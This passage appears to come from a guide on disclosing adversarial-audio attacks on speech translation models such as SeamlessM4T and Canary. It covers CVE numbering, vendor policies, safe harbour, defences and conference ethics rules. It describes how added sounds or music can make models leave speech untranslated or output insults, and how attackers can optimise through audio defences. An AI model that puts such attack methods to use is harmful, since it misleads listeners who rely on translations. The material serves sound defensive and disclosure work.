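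CERT/CC did not notify any vendors about the note because it considered the advice generic, and it left the severity fields blank. A finder can still cite the note as evidence that an established coordinator has treated this kind of failure as a security problem, though Meta could fairly answer that the note contains nothing specific to Seamless.

### Algorithm, model or product

Many companies track vulnerabilities by CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public catalogue number such as CVE-2019-8760. MITRE, a US non-profit, leads the CVE programme and authorises other organisations to issue numbers. Scanning tools compare the software on a company's machines with the catalogue. When US rules require civilian agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean numbered. The people who install updates can easily miss a flaw that has no number.

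Three of the note's four authors also worked on the paper by Spring and colleagues about what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE numbers. Spring and colleagues first considered assigning a number to the training algorithm. The CVE programme's rules at the time seemed to support a single number for gradient descent, because nobody knew a secure way to train a model with it. MD5, an old cryptographic algorithm, was a precedent because it has a CVE number for its weakness.

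Nobody owns gradient descent, so no company could release a corrected version of it. Many organisations also require their staff to fix numbered vulnerabilities promptly, and the only known remedy was to add layers of protection around the model. Several CERT/CC analysts therefore preferred to call the problem a general type of weakness. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation.

They also tried to score the note's severity with CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10 that scorers apply to a reasonable worst case. An algorithm has no typical use, so they considered a self-driving car. There, the attacker needs no login or help from the user, the fault spreads from the model to the vehicle, and the vehicle may crash. The score was 10.0, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

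For speech translation, the same formula gives very different scores depending on the setting. If an attacker posts an altered video that a web service translates automatically, and fully controls the translation but does no other damage, the score is 7.5. If the attacker has to bring a phone into the meeting room, needs favourable conditions and only partly corrupts the output, the score could be 2.0. A finder who gives a score should therefore say which setting they assumed.

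Spring and colleagues then considered giving the number to a trained model. Their example was a printed T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two widely used object detectors. A trained model has a version and can stay in use for years, so the advice can be more specific. They suggested infrared cameras, for instance, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. An entry for SeamlessM4T v2 could name the checkpoint and advise users to cut the recording when the speaker stops, which would block the one-second sound that Wu and colleagues played after the speech.

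The objection is that in 2020 attackers who knew a model's defences could defeat any trained model, so every new release would have an open CVE number from its first day. Spring and colleagues thought this might be a useful warning to anyone planning to rely on a model, but they also feared that researchers would see the number as a mark against their models and stop sharing them.

A product is the most familiar unit because most CVE entries concern a particular piece of software. The table shows how each choice would work for the untranslation attack.

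| Unit that gets the number | What the entry would describe | Who could act on it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Models trained by gradient descent can be fooled | No particular company | It adds nothing about Seamless |
| Trained model | Added sound can override the language token in SeamlessM4T v2 | Meta, and anyone who runs that version | It may stay open for years |
| Product | A named captioning app shows English when the user chose German | The company that makes the app | Other apps with the same model need their own entries |

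Under the 2020 rules for protocols and algorithms, if there is a secure way to use a protocol or algorithm that many products share, each product that fails to use it securely gets its own number. If there is no secure way, the shared protocol or algorithm gets a single number.

That test gives different results for the two attacks on Seamless. An app could detect the untranslation attack by checking whether the output is in the chosen language, which suggests separate numbers for the apps that don't check. The check would be only a partial fix, because the attacker could still leave the listener with no translation. It wouldn't catch the other attack, in which music makes the model produce a fluent insult in the right language. Unless someone finds a dependable filter for such music, a single number for the model makes more sense.

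Under the same rules, the programme had to accept a product owner's judgement that something was a vulnerability, so Meta could have settled the question for Seamless by agreeing with the finder. The rules changed when the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) took effect that August. They are now at version 4.2.0, so a finder who wants a CVE number should use the current edition.

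### CWE-1039 and the CVE programme's position

MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of mistake. A CVE entry records a case of one in a particular product. *CWE-1039*, first published in 2018 and last updated in April 2026, covers products that use machine learning to recognise complex inputs but don't properly detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to fool them. It gives audio as an example of a complex input and lists automated speech recognition among the affected technologies.

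A finder can cite CWE-1039 in a report on either attack, but it fits some uses of speech translation better than others. MITRE ties the weakness to "security-critical decisions", and its one observed example is a biometric login that accepts false data. A system that translates emergency calls and ranks them by urgency arguably makes such decisions, but a captioning app doesn't. MITRE also tells people to use the entry for real vulnerabilities only after careful review, partly because it has no more specific entries beneath it.

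The CVE programme has moved towards treating most AI problems as problems in products. In January 2025, a working group was still drafting the programme's position on AI-related vulnerabilities (CVE Board, 2025). Later that month, the group was clarifying its terms and setting limits on when to assign a CVE number (CVE Program, 2025). By October, the group had a draft playbook and told the CVE Board that most issues arise in the applications of AI models, not in the models themselves.

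The draft concentrates on problems such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, and unsafe ways of loading model files. The Board discussed whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post, which suggests guidance more than a binding rule. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI in July about the large number of reports from AI tools that find bugs in ordinary software.

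A company's policy can leave it unclear whether an attack on a speech model counts as a vulnerability. OpenAI (2025) issues CVE numbers for its own products, generally for software it distributes and not for faults on its servers. It excludes model behaviour such as hallucinations and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI distributes the speech model Whisper, so an attack on Whisper would meet the distribution condition, but OpenAI could still reject it by classing a false transcript as model behaviour.

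### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the most detailed argument against treating the model as the vulnerable component. For any proposed CVE, NVIDIA asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. In almost all cases, NVIDIA answers no to both.

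NVIDIA applies this reasoning to inputs that force a misclassification. It says the model "applies its parameters as trained", and the fault lies with an application that doesn't detect or limit hostile inputs. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form, for example. The database works as designed, and the website is at fault for passing the commands on.

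A model can work as trained and still have a vulnerability, just as software with an ordinary security bug runs exactly as its programmers wrote it. The bug is a vulnerability because an attacker can use it to do something that the owner or user never allowed. By that standard, music that makes Canary's translation include an insult the speaker never said can count as well.

The comparison with SQL injection is also weaker for audio. Web developers have well-tested ways to keep a visitor's text separate from database commands. A translation app has to accept whatever the microphone picks up, including music and background voices, and nobody has an equally dependable way to tell hostile sounds from harmless ones. CERT/CC adds that the filtering methods proposed by 2020 failed against attackers who knew about them.

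NVIDIA is more convincing when it argues that a vulnerability number would not help. Practically every speech model is vulnerable to adversarial audio, and an entry saying only that Canary is vulnerable would give users nothing to do. An entry would be useful if it named a checkpoint, a particular sound and a later version on which that sound no longer works. For most published attacks on speech models, no such later version exists.

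NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for models deliberately corrupted through their training data, because the altered weights are a specific file that people can track and replace. NVIDIA also has an interest in the outcome, because it publishes models that other companies build into their products, and under its argument those companies bear much of the responsibility.

But under this argument, NVIDIA has some responsibility too, because its hosted Canary service is an application. If the fault lies with applications that don't screen their audio, NVIDIA should accept a report about its own service. A finder could make this point in the first message.

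### What AI vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle vulnerability reports. They took the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and standard security contact files. They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% had a disclosure policy without rewards, and 8% offered only a contact address or similar channel. Just 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

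Piao and colleagues report that adversarial examples were in scope in four of five mentions (80%), compared with three of 11 for jailbreaks (27%). With so few mentions, one more exclusion would have lowered the figure for adversarial examples to 67%. Most of the 264 vendors had published no position on adversarial examples, so a finder can't assume that four in five would accept one.

How a finder labels an attack may affect whether the vendor accepts the report. A finder could describe the musical attack as an adversarial example or as harmful output, which was in scope in only 10 of 22 mentions. When vendors defined a vulnerability by its effect on a system, such as access to another customer's data, they accepted it in 29 of 32 mentions. A report that begins with "an outsider can replace the speaker's words" is therefore likely to do better than one that begins with "the model outputs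 offensive text", if the evidence supports that claim.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles, and divide the proactive one further.

| Profile | Vendors | Treatment of AI reports | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive: active supporters | 9 | Invite them and explain the scope in detail | Meta, Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face |
| Proactive: integrationists | 29 | List AI products or attacks in the ordinary policy | NVIDIA, Amazon, Apple |
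| Proactive: back channel | 8 | Take them outside the reward programme | OpenAI, Cohere, GitHub |
| Silent | 115 | Have a reporting channel but don't address AI vulnerabilities | Cursor, Zoom, Samsung |
| Restrictive | 103 | Have no channel (96) or refuse AI reports (7) | Otter, Tripadvisor, Nubank |

A vendor's profile doesn't determine how it will handle a particular report. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had no policy on AI vulnerabilities but had fixed at least one prompt injection. Even active supporters exclude some kinds of attack. The study covers published policies, so it can't show how often security teams accept reports of problems that their policies don't mention.

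Some of the companies that exclude AI problems gave reasons. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five said such problems were hard to reproduce. Four accepted the risk as low, and two said they couldn't patch the problem. Google wrote that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", and sends reports of abuse to a separate programme.

Google's point has some merit for speech translation. Seamless must be able to produce "You make me sick", because someone may really say it, and it must be able to transcribe English speech. Removing either ability would make the model worse. But a banking website must be able to transfer money, and a forged transfer is still a security failure. The finder objects that an outsider controls when the model uses the ability.

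Several of the other reasons are also weaker for speech translation models than for chatbots. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session, but a person who plays a sound in a meeting interferes with someone else's. The attacks on files are easy to reproduce on a fixed checkpoint, and they are close to Microsoft's description of adversarial perturbations as inputs that cause "a deterministic, but highly unexpected output". The room tests are less predictable, so a finder should report the file attacks first.

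Impact is the hardest point to prove. A wrong caption on a holiday video does little damage, and neither paper on Seamless documents harm to a real user. A finder could describe one realistic victim, such as a patient whose doctor relies on the translation, and show that the attack works on the kind of audio the doctor's software would receive.

A good report may not lead to a fix. Piao and colleagues write that an earlier team told the makers of several commercial language systems about an attack using invisible characters in text. The team received little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time.

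### Sending the report to Meta or NVIDIA

Meta is the more promising recipient for a report about model weights. Piao and colleagues classify it as an active supporter that gives significant attention to adversarial examples.

However, Meta asks for reports of security bugs in the Seamless "code", which may not cover adversarial examples. If a malformed audio file crashes the Seamless software, that is clearly a security bug. An adversarial recording runs through the same software without error, and only the translation is wrong. Meta could accept it as an attack on a model, or decide that the bounty programme for Seamless covers only software faults. Meta has also excluded some AI problems because they were hard to reproduce, so the finder should include full test details.

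A finder may not receive a reward. Wu and colleagues mention no payment from Meta for the untranslation attack. Across all the vendors they studied, Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public information about rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty paid the same as for ordinary vulnerabilities of equal severity, nine generally paid more, and four paid less. A programme may also refuse to pay people in certain countries because of export controls.

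NVIDIA provides a form and an email address for reporting security problems in any of its products, so a finder can use either to report an attack on Canary. NVIDIA will probably accept a report about its hosted service more readily than one about the downloadable weights, given its argument about applications. Even if it refuses to request a CVE number, it could add a warning to Canary's download page. The finder should ask for the warning separately, so that the discussion can continue if NVIDIA refuses the number.

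Piao and colleagues class NVIDIA among the integrationists, which have no separate prices for AI vulnerabilities. NVIDIA could still pay a finder under its ordinary rules, but this classification gives the finder little reason to expect payment.

The maker of an affected app may be the best recipient of a report, because almost everyone in this debate agrees that a product can have a vulnerability. Piao and colleagues recommend that app companies either forward reports to the model's developer or name the models they use and direct researchers to the right policy. If a captioning company does neither, the finder may have to write to both the company and NVIDIA.

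The finder should also read the policy's publication terms before submitting anything. OpenAI, for example, asks finders not to publicise a vulnerability while it works on a fix, and agrees a timeline with them once a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place. If nobody can fully repair a speech model, such a request could last indefinitely unless the finder's report sets a date. Keeping a dated copy of the policy also helps, since Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025.

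### Safe harbour and downloaded weights

Some companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules, a promise known as a safe harbour. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI, but only 18% of the others.

A safe-harbour clause matters most when a researcher tests somebody else's computer. Laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punish unauthorised access, and the clause can help show that the company gave permission. It covers only the testing that the company describes, and a researcher who copies customers' data or disrupts the service will usually lose its protection. It also doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies. For example, NVIDIA can permit tests of its own hosted Canary service, but not of a hospital's interpreting system that uses Canary.

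A finder who downloads the weights runs the attack on a private computer without entering anyone else's system, so the main legal question is whether the licence allows the work. Canary 1B v2's licence should allow it, and SeamlessM4T's noncommercial terms should cover ordinary academic research. SeamlessExpressive has narrower terms, which anyone testing it should read first.

A bounty can make it unclear whether an attack on SeamlessM4T is a noncommercial use, which the model's licence defines as one not primarily aimed at commercial advantage or payment. A doctoral student who receives an unexpected reward is probably safe. Someone who attacks the model only to earn bounties is less clearly safe, although it would embarrass Meta to sue over work it had offered to pay for. It would be safer for anyone who does this for a living to get written permission from Meta.

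A finder may still want to know whether an attack that works on a private copy also works on a live service. The developer can usually check this more safely on its own test system. If it declines, the finder should test only where the policy allows it, using a personal account, a few harmless recordings and no other customer's audio. The finder can demonstrate the attack as well with a neutral target phrase, such as "the train leaves at nine", as with an insult.

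Before testing the sound in a real meeting, the finder has to ask the people in the room, because they could receive a false translation and act on it. The vendor can't consent for them through its safe harbour. Permission to test also doesn't necessarily include permission to publish, so a finder should check that the safe harbour covers publication before releasing a working sound file, particularly if the company has rejected the report and sees no reason to discuss a date.

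## Whether a report can lead to a fix

Even a company that accepts an adversarial recording as a security problem may have no good way to stop similar attacks. Both teams that attacked Seamless tried defences, mostly by altering the audio before it reaches the model. Neither team showed that any defence reliably produces the right translation.

### Filtering the sound

An adversarial sound depends on fairly exact sample values, so a small change to the recording may break it. MP3 compression discards detail that people hardly notice, quantisation rounds each sample to one of a smaller set of values, and filters remove some frequencies. Wu and colleagues applied all of these to recordings from their untranslation attack and counted how many still came out in the source language. The table shows some of their results.

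| Processing | Single-recording attacks that survive | Universal attacks that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only frequencies below 1,000 Hz | 68.21% | 88.69% |
| Keep only 1,000 to 6,000 Hz | 61.54% | 97.69% |
| Quantisation, "512" setting | 59.49% | 66.84% |
| MP3 compression | 48.31% | 78.41% |
| Keep only 250 to 1,000 Hz | 46.15% | 53.98% |

The last filter stops the most attacks but also removes much of the speech. An old telephone line kept roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz, and many of the differences between consonants lie above 1,000 Hz. Wu and colleagues don't report how well Seamless translates ordinary speech after any of this processing, which a company would need to know before filtering every customer's audio.

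Their measure may also make the defences look better than they are. An attack counts as stopped if the output is no longer in the source language, so a German sentence with the wrong meaning would count as a success for the defence.

The universal sound survives better than the others, probably because its amplitude limit is thirty times higher. Wu and colleagues didn't test the simpler defence of cutting the recording when the speaker stops. That defence would need software to detect where the speech ends, and an attacker could look for a sound that the software misclassifies as more speech.

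In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu and colleagues tested similar processing on recordings and music that make Seamless produce an insult.

| Processing | Altered speech: successes in 60 | Music: successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 9 |
| Very faint random noise | 45 | 7 |
| Remove frequencies above 6,000 Hz | 35 | 8 |
| MP3 at 64 kilobits per second | 27 | 8 |
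| Resample to 12,000 samples per second | 21 | 4 |
| Quantise to 8 bits | 12 | 4 |

Quantisation stopped most of the insults but didn't restore the speaker's meaning. Liu and colleagues scored how close each translation was to the original meaning, with 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.03 without a defence and 0.14 with 8-bit quantisation. Removing the insult would help a conference speaker, but a doctor would still not know what the patient said. Liu and colleagues conclude that resisting such attacks is feasible if cost is no concern, which seems too hopeful given a score of 0.14.

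Eight-bit quantisation allows 256 values per sample. Wu and colleagues also tried a "256" setting, and 83.59% of their single-recording attacks survived it, compared with 12 of 52 for Liu and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that the untranslation attack mostly needs to change the first word, while an attack that produces a false sentence has to keep it coherent to the end. The comparison is rough because the added sounds also differed. Wu and colleagues call 256 and 512 numbers of levels, yet more attacks survived at 256, which should be the coarser setting. The results would make more sense if the numbers were step sizes on the scale of 16-bit audio, in which case "256" would still mean 8-bit quantisation and "512" would be coarser.

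### Cleaning the recording with a diffusion model

The best result came from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. The defence first adds random noise to the recording, which drowns out the sound computed for the attack along with some of the speech. The network then removes the noise and fills in what the clean speech probably sounded like. Wu and colleagues used WavePurifier, a published tool, with its default settings. After this defence, 15.46% of the single-recording attacks and 29.56% of the universal ones still worked.

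If that second figure applies to the universal sound's original success rate of 79.15%, the sound would still work on about 23% of recordings, and an attacker who can repeat it after every sentence would soon succeed.

Purification took 39.3 seconds on average for a clip of about 7.5 seconds, while translation took 1.0 second. At that speed, an hour of speech would take more than five hours to clean and about eight minutes to translate. A video platform could perhaps accept this delay for a few suspicious uploads, but a live interpreting service could not. Using fewer denoising steps would save time but might let more attacks through.

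Some defences work inside the model instead, such as the one the doctoral students in Abu Dhabi built for Qwen2-Audio. They designed it to stop harmful answers to spoken requests, so it would need new tests before anyone relied on it to prevent false translations.

### Why the decoder can't just block English

Wu and colleagues consider token masking as a fix for the untranslation attack but reject it as impractical. With masking, when the user asks for German, the developer would set the probability of every English token to zero, so that the decoder has to choose German ones.

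A strict mask on tokens from other languages would damage good translations, because many tokens belong to more than one language. In *Le train part à huit heures*, "train" and "part" are also English words, and a decoder that could not use them would have trouble writing ordinary French. People also borrow foreign words and keep names unchanged, and a strict mask would block those too.

Checking the language of the finished output avoids this problem, because the language of a whole sentence is much easier to identify than that of a single token. If the output is in English instead of German, the app could pass it to an ordinary text translator. The untranslation attack tends to produce a usable transcript, so the listener might still get a reasonable German sentence a moment later.

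Neither team tested this fallback, and it wouldn't catch a false sentence in German. But with it, the app would have blocked the easier attack without changing the model's weights.

### When the attacker knows the defence

All these results come from sounds computed without the defence in place. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could include the audio processing in the optimisation. Write t for the processing, such as MP3 compression at a random strength, and L for the attacker's loss. The attacker then looks for a sound d that works on average after the processing:

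minimise E[L(f(t(x + d)))], keeping |d| ≤ ε

E is the average over many random choices of t. Rounding has no useful gradient, but the attacker can apply it when running the model and ignore it when computing the gradient. The method takes more computing time but requires no new idea.

The music attack shows that this can work. Liu and colleagues prepared their music for echoes and background speech in the same way, and it often succeeded through a real loudspeaker, even though a room distorts sound in more ways than an MP3 file does. The 12 successes in 60 after quantisation are therefore best read as a result against an attacker who didn't expect quantisation.

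Diffusion purification would probably be harder to get around, since the attacker would have to compute gradients through many random denoising steps. Wu and colleagues didn't try such an attack.

A defence is also less effective when the developer publishes it. If Meta shipped a filter with Seamless, an attacker could download it and test attacks against it. NVIDIA could keep a filter on its hosted Canary service private and watch for people probing it. The same filter may therefore protect the hosted service for longer than the downloaded copies.

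### Retraining the model

A developer could instead teach the model to resist attacks. In adversarial training, the developer attacks each training recording and then trains the model to translate the attacked version correctly:

choose the weights that minimise Σ max L(x + d, y), with |d| ≤ ε

Here L is the ordinary training loss, y is the correct translation, and the maximum is over the sounds an attacker could add. If the search for that maximum takes ten steps, each training step needs about eleven times as much computation as before. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the extra computation at 100 to over 1,000 times, which would require a longer search or many more rounds of training. A developer could reduce the computation by starting from the existing weights.

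The resulting model is also usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues work out when this is worthwhile. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and every attack on the robust one fails. If a forged answer does as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the two models break even when:

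z = A × p

With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs under attack, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. A speech translation model probably faces far fewer attacks than that, but each may do more harm. If an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same reasoning gives:

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

Suppose one recording in 100,000 is an attack. If a forged caption is 100 times as bad as an ordinary error, the developer should give up no more than about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. If a forged emergency call is 10,000 times as bad, it could be worth giving up more than eight points. These inputs are guesses, and translation quality isn't simply right or wrong, but the two cases differ enough to matter.

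Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should prefer protections outside the model, partly because attacks are unlikely. Public weights weaken that reason because they make an attack much easier to compute. The rest of the argument applies well to Seamless, since Meta publishes one model for people with very different needs. A student who translates lectures has little reason to accept worse translations to protect a hospital. Meta could release a robust version as a separate file and let each user choose.

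Meta could also fine-tune the model to reduce the decoder's bias towards the source language when the user has asked for a translation. This might reduce accuracy less than general adversarial training would. It would not address the music, and Meta would need to test it against an attacker who knew about the change.

### Getting the fix to existing copies

A corrected checkpoint has to reach users whom the developer may not know. Hugging Face's standard loading software normally fetches the current file from a model's page. If Meta replaced the SeamlessM4T v2 file under the same name, many users would get the new weights the next time they loaded the model. Anyone who had set the software to load a specific earlier version, or who worked offline, would keep the old weights.

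If a developer quietly replaced the model file with a fixed version, researchers who use the model as a baseline would see their results change without explanation. A careful developer would more likely publish the new weights under a new name and leave the old file available. That is better for science, but users would get the fix only if they chose the new version.

If NVIDIA retrained Canary 1B v2 after a report and released the result as a new version, the fix would still have to go through several parties before it protected someone reading captions on a phone.

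| Step | Who has to act | Why the fix may stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the new checkpoint | NVIDIA | It may decide that the loss of accuracy is too great |
| Convert it to other formats | Vokra and others who publish converted copies | They may not notice the release or want to repeat the work |
| Find out about it | A captioning company | Nobody there may have looked at the download page since the first download |
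| Adapt it to the product | The captioning company | Its own fine-tuned version started from the old weights, so it has to fine-tune and test again |
| Install the new app | The person with the phone | If the model runs on the phone, an old app keeps the old weights |

NVIDIA controls only the first step. It can count downloads of the new file, but it can't tell from a download whether a company has replaced the old weights in its product.

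Fine-tuned copies are the hardest to fix. A company could try adding the difference between NVIDIA's old and new weights to its own version instead of repeating the fine-tuning, but it would still have to test whether the protection survived. Compressed copies, which store each weight with fewer bits, would need the same test. Rounding the weights might stop a particular adversarial sound from working, but it doesn't remove the underlying weakness.

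The developer can't recall the old weights either. The Creative Commons licences on SeamlessM4T and Canary are irrevocable, so people who already have a copy may keep using and sharing it under the same terms. Meta or NVIDIA could take down the download page, but this would also remove the most visible place for a warning.

A filter could reach more users than new weights. People run SeamlessM4T with Meta's own code or with Hugging Face's Transformers library, and many of them update that software for other reasons. If the library checked the output language by default, it would also protect fine-tuned models that use the same code. Its maintainers would probably accept a language check more readily than 8-bit quantisation, which degrades everyone's audio. Converted copies that run on other software would get neither defence.

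The easiest response is to amend the model card. In a day, Meta could write a useful warning for SeamlessM4T v2 that names the version, explains that added sound can leave speech untranslated or replace its meaning, and advises users to check the output language and not rely on the model alone for medical or legal conversations. Unlike a filter, the warning would give attackers nothing new to optimise against, since both attacks are already public.

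### Whether a warning changes anything

The developer or the finder could also write to known deployers, though one email may not achieve much. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) reports 475 ordinary security problems across 129 organisations, such as exposed databases and missing protection against forged email. In March, 40 of the organisations received private reports with advice on what to fix. Eight months later, about half of the critical and high-risk problems were gone, and the rate was the same for organisations that had not received a report.

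The study has a comparison group, which is rare in this field, but its result doesn't prove that warnings are useless. A trade newspaper published a summary in April, which may have prompted organisations that received no report to look for problems. The two groups may also have differed from the start. The recipients had ordinary faults with known remedies, whereas a company that runs Canary may not know what to do about an adversarial tune.

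A deployer may also have nobody to make a fix. Raff and colleagues cite an earlier sample of 28 companies, only six of which were ready to assign staff to making their models robust. Someone warning a captioning company should therefore ask for something small, such as a check on the output language, and plan to follow up.

### What vendors did about hidden characters

The best-documented report of this kind concerns text translation. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) hid characters in sentences that looked normal to a reader. Some were invisible, some were foreign letters that resemble Latin ones, and others changed the order in which the text appeared. When they replaced one "a" in "paypal" with its Cyrillic lookalike, Google Translate turned the word into the Russian for "father". In another example, a translation changed account number 1234 to 4321.

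The team tested systems from Facebook, Google, Hugging Face, IBM and Microsoft, and all were vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of hidden character. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, reports that the team told four suppliers of large language systems about its findings before publication.

Boucher submitted his doctoral dissertation, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), in December 2023. He writes that more than two years after the team contacted the companies, "virtually no changes have been made". The exception was Google, whose translator had apparently received an update that made it resist invisible characters and lookalike letters, though characters that reverse the text still worked against it.

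Boucher suggests several reasons. Retraining a large model takes time and money, and data scientists are less used to shipping urgent patches than operating-system programmers are. People also expect less dependability from machine learning. Inside a company, the security team and the language team can each expect the other to deal with the problem.

The cost of retraining can't explain much of this case, because most of the attack could be countered without it. Boucher and colleagues point out that many applications could delete invisible characters before the text reaches the model. Some languages, such as Persian, use a few of these characters in normal spelling, so a filter would need exceptions. The team also tested a broader defence, which turns the text into an image and reads it back with character recognition. It stopped every attack except some of those with lookalike letters, but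 lowered the translator's BLEU score by 6.2%.

Adversarial audio has no comparable list of characters to delete. If large companies left a fairly easy text fix undone for two years, someone who reports a flaw in Seamless has little reason to expect a harder fix quickly.

However, the same researchers had far more success when they reported a similar attack on program code. The attack, which they called Trojan Source, used hidden characters to make code look harmless to a human reviewer while the computer ran something else. They spent 99 days on coordinated disclosure, and the makers of dozens of compilers, code editors and code repositories released patches.

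The two problems were reported differently, so the outcomes don't by themselves show that software companies fix code and neglect models. For the language systems, Boucher and his colleagues only notified contacts at the companies, because they doubted that bounty programmes would accept such a problem. For Trojan Source, they worked through bounty programmes and CERT/CC, and the press paid much more attention. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022), one vendor wanted a web form, another used an outside bounty platform, and others preferred email. This was tedious, but the report reached people whose job was to arrange a patch. A finder with an attack on Seamless should use the formal channel even if a friend works on the model, and ask that both the security team and the model's developers see the report.

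Publication didn't force a fix for the language systems either. *Fall of Giants* (2021) described a related attack that used invisible characters against translation services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, about two months before *Bad Characters* appeared. In its example, Google Translate rendered "I wanna kill you" as "I love you" in Italian. Although two papers had made the weakness public, Boucher still found few changes at the end of 2023, which counts against the argument that publicity makes companies act.

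This account comes from the researchers. The companies might describe their response differently, and they may have added protections that an outside test wouldn't reveal. Attitudes have changed since 2021, when the team doubted that a bounty programme would accept the report. Piao and colleagues now count Meta, Google and Microsoft among the companies that actively invite reports about AI, so a report today is more likely to reach someone who considers it part of their job.

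The only recorded step for the attack on Seamless is that Wu and colleagues shared their findings with Meta. But researchers can check for themselves whether a company has changed the weights of an open-weight model. They can compare the SHA-256 fingerprint of the file on the download page with that of the file used in the attack. If the fingerprints match, the weights haven't been fixed, and the old attack audio should still work under the same settings. If they differ, researchers can replay the old audio and compute new attacks against the new file. Boucher's retest of the same systems two years later is a good model, and researchers could promise a similar retest in their original report.

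## What conferences require of authors and what authors release

A company can ignore a report about adversarial audio, but authors must follow a security conference's rules to publish there. For its 2026 security symposium, USENIX could reject a paper if its authors hadn't told the developer about a vulnerability or had kept their code private without a good reason. Both rules apply to authors who attack a speech model that nobody can fully repair.

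### Written rules and common practice

Koch and colleagues compared what conferences ask of authors with what authors report. They read the calls for papers issued by ten highly ranked security and privacy venues from 2018 to 2026. These calls set out each conference's topics, deadlines and rules. When a call had gone offline, they looked for an archived copy.

At least for written rules, their own account of the calls for papers doesn't support the claim in their introduction that peer review at all major security venues requires responsible disclosure. By their descriptions, 44 of the 85 calls they could obtain never mentioned disclosure. ACM CCS, one of the best-known security conferences, first mentioned it in 2026, as an example of how authors might reduce harm. But NDSS has asked authors since at least 2019 to discuss their disclosure plan if they report a potentially high-impact vulnerability.

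Reviewers may expect disclosure even when the call for papers doesn't mention it, so Koch and colleagues also looked at published papers. They searched titles and abstracts for security papers that contained "vulnerability" and some form of "detect", and for privacy papers that contained some form of "violate" and named a privacy law, either the EU's GDPR or California's CCPA. They left out papers that only proposed defences or theory.

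The study included all 19 matching privacy papers. Far more security papers matched, so the researchers grouped each year's conferences by disclosure policy and drew one paper at random from each group. There were two groups in 2018 and three in each of the next seven years, which gave 23 papers.

| Reported disclosure | Security papers | Privacy papers |
|---|---|---|
| To everyone responsible | 16 | 4 |
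| To some of them | 1 | 3 |
| None | 6 | 12 |

Two of the six security papers without a disclosure gave a reason. One team found that the newest version of the software had already fixed its bugs. Another couldn't identify the people responsible because they were anonymous users of a blockchain. Someone who attacks Canary similarly can't contact unknown deployers, but can write to NVIDIA.

The security sample is small, and one paper represents a group of conferences regardless of the group's size. Even if the 23 were a simple random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about half to about 85%. Koch and colleagues also acknowledge that their privacy search favours papers about legal compliance and would miss authors who told a company but didn't mention it in print.

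None of the 23 security papers in the study attacks a machine-learning model, which is a more serious limit for speech models. A few use machine learning to find bugs in ordinary software, and others concern subjects such as Bitcoin, browser extensions and wireless charging. The figure of 16 in 23 is therefore a poor guide to how often people who attack speech models tell the developer.

None of the security papers mentions any step to get a vulnerability patched beyond reporting it. By that standard, authors who report a vulnerability to Meta have followed the custom even if Meta never acts.

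### From considering harm to listing who could suffer it

USENIX has changed its wording several times. In 2023, according to Koch and colleagues, its organisers began to expect authors to "carefully consider and address" the harm that their research or its publication could cause. The organisers named disclosure as one way to reduce that harm. For 2025, they asked authors to consider and address harm "proactively" and gave financial loss as an example of a bad outcome.

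USENIX was more specific in its separate ethics guidelines for 2025, the year of the untranslation paper. It expected researchers to disclose a vulnerability as soon as they discovered it, because attackers might find it too and a fix could take time. Authors who hadn't disclosed before submitting risked rejection or a request for revisions unless they had a convincing argument for waiting.

The untranslation paper contains no argument for delay, so its authors may well have told Meta before they submitted it. This is only an inference, because authors didn't have to follow the guidelines precisely. They also weren't asked to report the date or outcome of any disclosure.

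For 2026, USENIX required an ethics appendix of up to one page. It expected authors to analyse the ethics of their work by stakeholder, meaning any person or organisation that the research or its publication could affect, or to justify a different approach. Authors had to describe the possible effects on each stakeholder and say which harms they had reduced and which remained. They also had to explain why they went ahead with the research and, separately, why they decided to publish. USENIX suggested starting from the principles in the Menlo Report, a set of ethical guidelines for computer security research. It also told authors to state to whom they had disclosed vulnerabilities and what the outcome was.

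For the musical attack on Canary, such an analysis might look like this:

| Stakeholder | Possible harm | What the authors could do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
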